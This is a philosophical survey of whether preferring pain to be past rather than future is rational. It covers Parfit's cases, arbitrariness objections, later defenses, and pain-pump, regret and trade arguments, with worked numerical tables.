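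Whether believing that time passes causes the bias is a separate question from whether time does pass, since the belief could be false and still cause the bias, or true and not cause it. Experiments have given mixed results. People's answers didn't follow the pattern expected if the belief explained the bias, but people became more biased when asked to imagine believing that time passes. The feeling that goes with imagining this may partly explain the increase. *Bias Towards the Future* lists separate experiments on beliefs about time and on the experience of it. *Future bias in action* reports that non-philosophers agree only weakly that time seems to them to pass, so its passage may be less obvious to ordinary people than philosophers suppose.

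Parfit objects to the appeal to time's passage with the case of an exile who learns that his mother suffered for months before she died. If past suffering can't matter because time has moved on, the exile has no reason to be distressed, since her suffering is as much in the past as his own old pains. Most people would find it hard to believe that his distress is irrational.

Some would say that Parfit feels sympathy for his mother, which can be about the past, and that only concern has to be about the future. Parfit answers that if this were right, his feelings would change greatly when he found out that she had already died. He thinks they would hardly change, because he could do nothing for her even while he believed she was still suffering, and so his concern was only ever sadness.

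Someone who believes that time passes could say instead that past suffering matters *less*. Parfit disagrees. He argues that a past pain is completely past, so it makes no sense to discount it by half. His argument seems too quick. Being somebody else's child isn't a matter of degree either, and most parents think it justifies caring less about that child than about their own, but not being completely indifferent. The passage of time might justify a partial discount in the same way, but the believer would still have to explain why it justifies any discount at all.

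Parfit concludes that a Self-interest Theorist has two views left to defend, depending on the truth about time:

- If time's passage is an illusion, it can't be irrational to be temporally neutral. To condemn near bias, the theorist must condemn future bias too, and say that it is irrational to be relieved when an agony is over.
- If time does pass, he can say that past suffering can't matter, and that distant future pains matter fully because they will one day be present. He must then say that it is irrational to be distressed by a dead mother's suffering.

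Parfit expects readers to find both consequences hard to believe. The theorist could also insist on neutrality even if time passes, but then he has to explain what is wrong with minding an agony more while it is happening. Parfit suggests he could answer that people may mind present pain more but shouldn't let this affect their decisions. They shouldn't, for example, stop a pain now if that means a worse one later. Parfit thinks the theorist's need to choose between the two views is a further weakness, since nobody can be sure that near bias is irrational while undecided about why.

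### Is the difference arbitrary?

Neutralists say that these defenses fail because nothing about the past justifies caring less about it. In Podgorski's version of their argument, a rational person's preferences ignore arbitrary differences, and the difference between past and future is arbitrary. A difference is arbitrary if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another. Preferring chocolate ice cream to vanilla isn't arbitrary, because the person enjoys the taste more. Podgorski's example of a preference that seems arbitrary is that of Garfield, who hates pain on Mondays. He would rather have an operation without anesthetic on a Tuesday than the same operation with anesthetic on a Monday, though Monday pain feels no different to him.

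Followers of Hume may deny that even Garfield is irrational. They think reason can't criticize what people want for its own sake if their wants are consistent, and Garfield's are. Anyone who thinks he is making a mistake still has to decide whether being past is like being on a Monday. The comparison is more appealing if time doesn't pass, because past and future then look like left and right. But calling the difference arbitrary only means that there is no reason to care about it, which is what the two sides disagree about. The neutralist's best evidence is that nobody has managed to state a reason. This gives neutrality some support, but some reasons may have no further explanation, and the Self-interest Theorist had the same trouble explaining why it matters who feels a pain.

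In *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases*, Latham, Miller and colleagues (2024) describe another way to argue for neutrality, which is to show that the bias varies with something else that shouldn't matter, rather than to claim that timing never matters. They suggest using whether the event is good or bad, because people are more future-biased about bad events. They reject older versions of the argument, about disgraces and other people's pain, because surveys have found the bias there too, though it was much weaker for events like embarrassing photographs. But someone who discounts past pains more than past pleasures could remove the unevenness by discounting both equally, and would still be biased toward the future.

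Brink argues from the instability of the patient's preference. The patient prefers the ten-hour operation only between the two dates, and then switches back. Brink compares him with the weak-willed person in Plato's *Protagoras*, who judges beforehand that an indulgence isn't worth its consequences and regrets it afterwards. This person thinks the pleasure worth having only when it is close, so it is sensible to distrust that judgment. Brink thinks the patient's hope in the hospital bed may deserve the same distrust.

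But a single steady attitude can produce all three of the patient's preferences. Suppose he always gives an hour of past pain one twentieth the weight of an hour of future pain, and adds up the weighted hours.

| When he is asked | Ten hours, earlier day | One hour, later day | He prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before both | 10 | 1 | One hour |
| Between them | 0.5 | 1 | Ten hours |
| After both | 0.5 | 0.05 | One hour |

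Nothing about his values has changed from one row to the next. Only his place in time has. Socrates's weak-willed man misjudges how large the nearby pleasure is, while the patient knows throughout that ten hours of surgery are worse than one. (If he gave past pain no weight at all, he wouldn't care which operation he'd had once both were over. So the preferences Brink describes require a partial bias.)

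The odd preference comes between two sensible ones, but that also matters less than it seems. If the ten-hour operation came at the age of twenty and the one-hour operation at seventy, the patient would spend fifty years preferring the longer one, and nobody would blame that on the heat of the moment. The instability therefore looks like a consequence of caring whether pain is past or future, not separate evidence that it is wrong to care. But this doesn't show that the patient is right, because Garfield also applies a steady rule. Brink isn't sure that his objections together defeat the intuition behind Parfit's case.

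### Later defenses

In *One Life to Lead*, Scheffler argues that people who fully internalized neutrality would find it harder to form and keep the relationships they value most. His argument challenges Parfit's belief that people would be better off without the bias toward the future.

The London Review of Books' review of *One Life to Lead* discusses Scheffler's example of grief. Grief normally fades, and people think it should, even though the person they lost is still dead. Scheffler thinks neutralists miss this because they ignore that lives run in one direction. Marginal Revolution gives another of his examples, in which someone who will write six good books in their life cares how many they have already written and how many are still to come.

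These examples make it hard to believe that timing should never affect how people feel, but they do less to justify the patient's preference for past pain over future pain. Grief fades as time passes after a loss, which is different from caring less about a pain as soon as it is over. A writer may want books ahead of her because she wants something to work on, but the patient has no such use for an operation.

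Karhu defends the patient's hope more directly. He argues that people care about what comes later in their own lives, not what comes later in the history of the world. The two differ only in cases of time travel. Suppose you will travel to the year 1350 tomorrow and suffer ten hours of agony when you arrive. The agony is centuries in the past, but you would presumably dread it as much as if it were going to happen here. Suppose instead that you suffered ten hours of agony in your youth and have since moved to the fourteenth century. That pain is now centuries in the future, but you would hardly mind it.

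If this is right, the dispute about whether time passes has little bearing on the patient's case. His attitude to earlier and later parts of his own life would need justifying, and most of the obvious links between these parts give him no reason to favor the future. Podgorski notes that people share about as many beliefs and values with their recent past selves as with their near future selves, and that they know their past selves better.

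Karhu therefore appeals to causation, which runs in one direction. Suppose that you will vanish tonight and that, by pure chance, an exact duplicate will appear in your bed. This seems nearly as bad as death, because nothing about the duplicate's life depends on yours. Learning instead that *you* are the duplicate, and that the original vanished last night, would be unsettling but far less terrible. Karhu suggests that self-interested concern runs only forward, from a person to those whose lives causally depend on his. It would then be rational to care about one's future self in a way that it isn't rational to care about one's past self.

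Karhu also has an argument that doesn't assume future bias. Suppose surgeons divide a man's brain and put each half into a new body, so that two people, Lefty and Righty, wake up with his memories and character. Before the operation, the man should care fully about what will happen to each of them. If such concern also applied to the past, Lefty should care fully about the original man. Lefty should then share the man's interests, including his interest in Righty, and so care about Righty's pain as much as his own. That seems absurd, so Karhu concludes that such concern doesn't apply to the past. But it is doubtful that Lefty should share all the man's interests. A neutralist can say that Lefty should care about the pains the man suffered without taking on his hopes for Righty. Karhu admits that these two kinds of concern can differ, but doubts that they can rationally differ by much.

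This defense would explain the exile's grief. A son isn't linked to his mother's future by the chain that links him to his own, so he has no special reason to discount her past. But if concern extends only to the future, people should give their own past pains no weight, and most people seem to give them some. Karhu suggests instead that concern is merely weaker toward the past, although he concedes that without further explanation this comes close to assuming what he wants to prove.

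It is also uncertain whether people care only about their personal future. Karhu reports that the philosopher Kristie Miller would expect people to accept one unit of pain tomorrow if this reduced yesterday's pain from seven units to five. Karhu says he would rather leave yesterday's pain at seven and avoid the pain tomorrow. People in the alien experiment split in much the same way.

Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, rejects the whole dispute, arguing that the patient's preference is neither rational nor irrational. On her view, we can call a preference rational or irrational only if the person can picture both options well enough to compare them. To judge how bad the ten-hour operation was, the patient has to imagine it from the inside, as happening now. But his preference depends on the operation being over, so he must also picture it as past, and he can't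 picture one experience as both present and past. Imagining a memory of it won't help, because the operation he has to picture is one he doesn't remember.

Near bias could still be irrational on Phillips's view, because people can show it by choosing a worse pain later over a milder one now, whatever they can picture. This would remove the need to explain why one bias is acceptable and the other isn't. But the patient doesn't seem to need a single picture that shows both how bad the surgery was and that it is over. He can imagine it as present to find out how bad it was, then bear in mind that it happened yesterday. Phillips accepts that readers may prefer to give up her condition on picturing the options.

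Podgorski doubts most of the main arguments on both sides. He suggests that people's direct reactions to cases like Parfit's may be the best evidence. If so, it is more important to know how far to trust them. The alien experiment gives some reason for caution, since people were less likely to call the extra past shocks better when they could prevent those shocks.

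## Can preferring past pain lead someone to choose badly?

The patient in Parfit's case has a hope but no choice to make, so his preference does him no harm. By contrast, someone like Proximus ends up with more pain by acting on near bias. Moller, whom Podgorski quotes, thought future bias couldn't cause this kind of harm, since nobody can choose between a past event and a future one. That would give defenders of the hybrid view a reason to condemn only near bias. Several philosophers have tried to rebut this argument with cases in which future bias leads people to make worse choices.

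### Insurance against a past you don't know

Nobody can change what happened yesterday, but a person may have to act without knowing what it was. In *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, Dougherty (2011) uses this uncertainty to connect future bias with insurance. People buy insurance to make the worst possibility less bad. If someone is unsure about his own past, how much past pain matters to him can affect which possibility he regards as the worst.

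The argument also depends on risk aversion, which here means being willing to accept more expected pain to make the worst outcome less bad. Dougherty gives an example with money. A lottery ticket with an equal chance of paying $20 or nothing is worth $10 on average. A risk-averse person might swap it for a ticket that pays either $8.50 or $10.50, though that ticket is worth only $9.50 on average. People who buy fire insurance from a profitable company make a similar trade.

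Hare's *Time* (2013) has a version with simple numbers. A patient is on one of two courses of treatment, which we can suppose are equally likely. Course A involves ten minutes of pain on Tuesday and five on Thursday. Course B involves ten minutes on Thursday only. On Wednesday, amnesia keeps him from knowing which course he is on.

On Monday the hospital offers him a deal that takes one minute off Thursday's pain if he is on course A and adds two minutes if he is on course B. On Wednesday it offers him a deal that adds two minutes if he is on course A and takes one minute off if he is on course B. He knows about both offers from the start, and his decision on Monday does not affect his decision on Wednesday.

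| Monday's deal | Wednesday's deal | Course A: Tuesday + Thursday | Course B: Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | 10 + 5 | 10 |
| Accept | Refuse | 10 + 4 | 12 |
| Refuse | Accept | 10 + 7 | 9 |
| Accept | Accept | 10 + 6 | 11 |

On Monday all the pain is still ahead. Course A would mean fifteen minutes of pain and course B ten, so he wants protection against course A. Monday's deal changes these totals to fourteen and twelve. His expected pain goes up by half a minute, but the worst outcome is a minute shorter, so he accepts if he is risk-averse enough.

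On Wednesday, Tuesday is over. If he gives past pain no weight, course A now means only the four minutes still to come, while course B means twelve. So he wants protection against course B. Wednesday's deal changes the four to six and the twelve to eleven. Again he pays half a minute on average to improve his worst outcome. (Hare's online draft swaps the letters when it explains which course the patient fears on which day, but its numbers are right.)

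He now faces six minutes on Thursday if he is on course A, or eleven if he is on course B. Without the deals he would have faced five or ten, so he has given himself an extra minute of pain on either course and gained nothing. Dougherty calls such a person a pain pump. This can happen even if the bias isn't absolute. If the patient gave past pain half weight, Wednesday's deal would change the weighted totals from nine and twelve to eleven and eleven, which still improves the worst outcome.

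An equally risk-averse but temporally neutral patient also accepts Monday's deal, but he refuses Wednesday's. On Wednesday he still counts Tuesday's ten minutes, so he compares fourteen minutes on course A with twelve on course B. Wednesday's deal would change these to sixteen and eleven, which is worse both on average and in the worst case. By refusing it, he keeps the protection he wanted and ends up with fourteen or twelve minutes instead of fifteen or ten.

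Even if the biased patient sees the trouble coming, he wants to accept each offer, whatever he does about the other. Refusing on Wednesday would leave him with four or twelve minutes, not the original five or ten, and he prefers six or eleven. If he expects to accept Wednesday's deal, refusing Monday's would make his totals seventeen or nine, and he prefers sixteen or eleven. Dougherty points out that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do what suits them best and both end up worse off, except that here the two people are the same man on Monday and on Wednesday.

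### Is future bias to blame?

Dougherty hesitantly blames future bias. He allows that people can change their preferences without being irrational, as when a young liberal becomes a middle-aged conservative. But the conservative has rejected his old views, whereas the patient approves of both his Monday and his Wednesday preferences the whole time. Dougherty thinks that someone who endorses all his preferences should be able to act on them as a single person with a single plan. He still finds his conclusion hard to believe, since it requires people not to care whether a root canal is over or will start in a minute.

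One could blame risk aversion instead. Greene and Sullivan, who also reject future bias, doubt that it is rational to be risk-averse about pain. Insuring against financial loss makes sense partly because each further loss matters more than the one before. But if every minute of pain hurts equally, it is unclear why anyone should accept more expected pain to avoid the risk of a long stretch of it. Podgorski thinks this conclusion is hasty. A person may dislike the gamble itself without thinking that twenty minutes of pain is more than twice as bad as ten, and some theories of rational choice permit this. The pain pump therefore depends on a disputed claim about risk.

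Hare denies that falling for the pump shows any irrationality. He borrows a story called Satan's Apple from the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to Eve one at a time, at 11:00, 11:30, 11:45 and so on, finishing by noon. She will lose Eden if she eats infinitely many slices but can stay if she eats only finitely many. Eve likes apple but likes Eden far more. No single slice makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number, so she does better to eat each one, and by noon she has eaten them all and lost Eden.

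Nobody would call Eve irrational for preferring Eden to exile, or more apple to less. Hare suggests that we can fault someone for not doing something only if, at some time, deciding to do it would have made her do it. No single decision of Eve's could settle how many slices she would eat. Likewise, the patient could never decide to refuse both deals, because the decision on Monday did not control the one on Wednesday.

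Dougherty is wary of drawing general lessons from puzzles about infinity, but Hare's principle doesn't depend on infinity. Its main drawback is that it also rules out a standard argument against circular preferences. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to strawberry, strawberry to vanilla, and vanilla to chocolate will pay a little to trade vanilla for strawberry, then strawberry for chocolate, then chocolate for vanilla. She ends up with what she started with, minus the money. If she never had control over all the trades at once, Hare can't use her loss to show that she is irrational. He accepts this, though it is a little awkward for him because his own argument about the daughter's operation assumes that circular preferences are irrational. But he could say that they are faulty for a simpler reason, which is that they leave a person with no best option even when nobody is offering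 trades.

If the patient *could* commit himself on Monday, he would accept Monday's deal and arrange to refuse Wednesday's, as the neutral patient does. So he loses the extra minute only because he can't commit himself. Neutrality still has a practical advantage, since the neutral patient doesn't need to commit himself in advance.

*Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* describes an experiment on how many people have both attitudes. The researchers tested 100 philosophy undergraduates and kept the 75 who answered every comprehension question correctly. They used Dougherty's original numbers: either four hours of surgery on Tuesday and one on Thursday, or three hours on Thursday. The experiment used pills in place of Hare's deals, and taking both pills guaranteed one extra minute of pain.

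The researchers expected most of the students to take both pills, but only 19 did, or about a quarter. Another 18 took only the early pill, 15 took only the late one, and 23 took neither. Taking one pill did not reliably predict whether a student would take the other. The researchers conclude that about a quarter of people are open to being pain pumped. But about a quarter of the students would also have taken both pills if they had tossed a coin for each one, so the result is weak evidence that anyone was acting on a settled pair of preferences.

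The researchers' argument about blame doesn't depend on these numbers. They point out that two attitudes can each be reasonable and still cause trouble when combined, just as each of the three ice cream preferences is fine on its own. Dougherty had considered this and thought it looked like special pleading, because nobody has any sense of why future bias and risk aversion shouldn't be combined. The researchers answer that his own argument shows why, about as clearly as the ice cream trades show what is wrong with circular preferences. This seems right, but future bias would again be suspect if it also caused trouble when combined with some other reasonable attitude.

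### Avoiding regret

In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan argue that preferring pain to be in the past can lead people to choose badly if they also want to avoid regret. By regret they mean only a preference for having done otherwise. According to their principle, which Bnefsi quotes in *Future Bias and Regret*, people who know exactly what their options will bring may rationally avoid an option they know they will regret in favor of one they know they will never regret.

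For people biased toward the future, this permission leads to two kinds of bad planning. One is needless delay. Jack wins a free meal at a French restaurant and can have it on any night that week. Every night is equally convenient, and the meal would be equally good. If he goes on Monday, on Tuesday he will wish the meal were still to come. The same is true of every night but the last, so the principle allows him to wait until then, though nothing about the meal gives him a reason to. Kauppinen adds in *Agency, Experience, and Future Bias* that if the offer had no final date, Jack could keep putting the meal off forever.

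The other kind of bad planning is choosing less pleasure overall. Suppose Billy can have two cookies now or one later. If he eats the two, he will then wish he had one to look forward to. The principle therefore seems to let him choose the single cookie.

Greene and Sullivan think this planning is plainly irrational and see nothing wrong with wanting to avoid regret, so they blame future bias. They also find the hybrid view untenable for this reason. Near bias looks irrational because it leads people to choose a lesser good over a greater one, while future bias seemed not to affect choices. If future bias also leads people to choose lesser goods, anyone who rejects near bias should reject future bias too and give equal weight to every part of life.

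Sullivan revised the argument in *Time Biases* (2018). Timmerman (2020), in *Review of Time Biases*, explains that Sullivan argues against near bias from the principle that a rational person always prefers her life from now on to go as well as possible. This principle doesn't cover the past, so Sullivan still needs a principle about regret to argue against future bias. Her new version of the regret principle covers what people may prefer as well as what they may choose, and it applies only if they have all the relevant information and always will. The cookie example now gives definite times, so that someone can have two cookies at three o'clock or one at five. If he gives past pleasures no weight and takes the two, at four o'clock he will wish he had waited for the one.

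To test the principle with Parfit's amounts of pain, suppose that on Monday a patient must choose between ten hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday.

| Day | If he chose ten hours on Tuesday | If he chose one hour on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, after choosing | Regrets it | No regret |
| Wednesday | No regret | Regrets it |
| Friday | Regrets it, unless his bias is absolute | No regret |

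On Wednesday, the patient who chose the single hour wishes he had chosen the ten hours, which would now be over. But he would have regretted that choice too, starting on Monday. The principle lets him avoid an option he would regret only if he has another that he would never regret. He has no such option, so the principle doesn't give him permission to make the foolish choice of ten hours.

The cookie case has a similar weakness. If Billy gives past pleasures any weight, once both times have passed he will always wish he had eaten two cookies instead of one. He would therefore regret the single cookie as well, so the principle doesn't permit him to choose it. The case works only against absolute future bias, which seems to be rare. Jack's case does work against partial bias, but only if he loses nothing by waiting. If the last night's meal were slightly worse, he would eventually regret having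 waited for it.

Bnefsi reports that Dale Dorsey and Christian Tarsney question both whether the planning in Greene and Sullivan's argument is irrational and whether it is always permissible to avoid certain regret. Their doubt about the planning is strong in Jack's case. He has to pick some night, and if they are all equally good, it is hard to see what mistake he makes by picking the last. An offer with no final date is different because he might never eat at all, but then he would at some point regret whichever night he chose.

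Timmerman gives a good reason to doubt the regret principle itself. Imagine one option that brings eleven units of good and one unit of pain, and another that brings five units of good and no pain. You would regret choosing the first only while you were in pain, and you would never regret choosing the second. So the principle permits you to choose the second and give up most of the good, which seems irrational whatever you think about the past. Sullivan could add that people must always choose the greater future good, but Timmerman thinks this would make the regret principle redundant.

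Bnefsi's own reply about Jack is that his regret is temporary, because once the last possible night has passed he no longer minds which night he chose. Bnefsi holds that it is rational to avoid a regret that is sure to come only if the regret would be permanent. This seems too strict, since a few days of regret could reasonably break a tie between equally good nights. Bnefsi says that Billy will regret either choice, because whenever he eats the single cookie he will wish he had saved it for later. He should therefore pick the less regrettable choice, which is to have two cookies. This is a good answer to the original story, where the single cookie has no set time, but it doesn't answer Sullivan's version, where Billy can't put it off past five o'clock.

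### What a past hour is worth

*Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (Dougherty 2015) offers another argument, which doesn't depend on risk aversion or a wish to avoid regret. It concerns trades between pain or pleasure and other goods. Dougherty's character Victoria gives a past hour one fifth the weight of a future hour. She plans to spend Sunday clearing trash from a riverbank, which she hates, and decides that five hours of it would be a fair sacrifice. After five hours, she reasons that they are now past and so equal only one future hour. She concludes that she still owes four hours and goes back to work.

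Kauppinen adds that the four extra hours will shrink in the same way once she has done them. (Each new shift is four fifths as long as the one before, so her total gets closer and closer to 25 hours, and she never feels that she has finished.)

Victoria then visits a restaurant where customers pay whatever the meal is worth to them. Before eating, she thinks fifty minutes of pleasure are worth $50. Afterwards she thinks they are worth $10, so she pays $10.

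Dougherty says that she is irrational to change her price. She can spend each dollar or hour only once in her life, so she needs a settled view of what it should buy. But if a minute of pleasure is worth exactly a dollar to her whether it is past or future, she should be indifferent between a past minute and a future one. So she can't keep the same price for both and still be biased toward the future when she compares them.

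A defender of future bias can deny that the price should stay the same. Dougherty accepts that this response is reasonable for someone who feels more sure about Parfit's patient than about Victoria. He claims only that her behavior should make people somewhat less confident that future bias is rational, and that several such arguments together might change their minds. He also says that people already make these trades neutrally, which is doubtful. In the data entry experiment, people wanted more money for work they had yet to do than for the same work they had already done.

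Kauppinen agrees that Victoria is irrational but thinks Parfit's patient is not. On his view, someone who acts on a judgment of how good or bad an experience is has to keep that judgment afterwards, unless he learns something new. Someone who never acts on such a judgment may let it change as the experience moves into the past. Victoria chose to work for five hours because she thought that was enough, so she has to keep thinking so. The patient in Hare's example accepted Monday's deal because he counted Tuesday's ten minutes in full, so he has to keep counting them in full on Wednesday and refuse the second deal. Parfit's patient never chose anything, so he can hope for whatever he likes.

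Kauppinen tests this view by imagining a patient who can choose between a four-hour operation on Tuesday and a two-hour one on Thursday, and who sensibly chooses Thursday. When he wakes on Wednesday, he may be slightly disappointed that the operation isn't over, but he shouldn't wish that he had chosen differently. If a nurse tells him that the hospital made a mistake and operated on Tuesday, he can be relieved, because his choice had no effect on what happened.

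An obvious objection is that Kauppinen tailored his rule to fit the cases. He replies that the critics' own arguments support the rule. They object to preferences that change over time because acting on them causes trouble, so their objection doesn't apply to a preference that nobody acts on.

His rule has some strange results. If a patient's mother chose the Thursday operation for him, he may wish on Wednesday that she had chosen Tuesday. If he then finds out that he chose it himself, he has to stop wishing this, although the pain and its timing are the same. Kauppinen doesn't find this odd, because people have to own their choices in a way they don't have to own other people's.

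Hare's example is harder for Kauppinen if the patient receives only Wednesday's offer. Kauppinen allows the patient to hope that he is on course A, with most of his pain behind him. But the patient can't act on that hope without treating Tuesday's pain as less important than he thought it was on Monday. So he has to refuse insurance against course B, even though Kauppinen allows him to dread that course.
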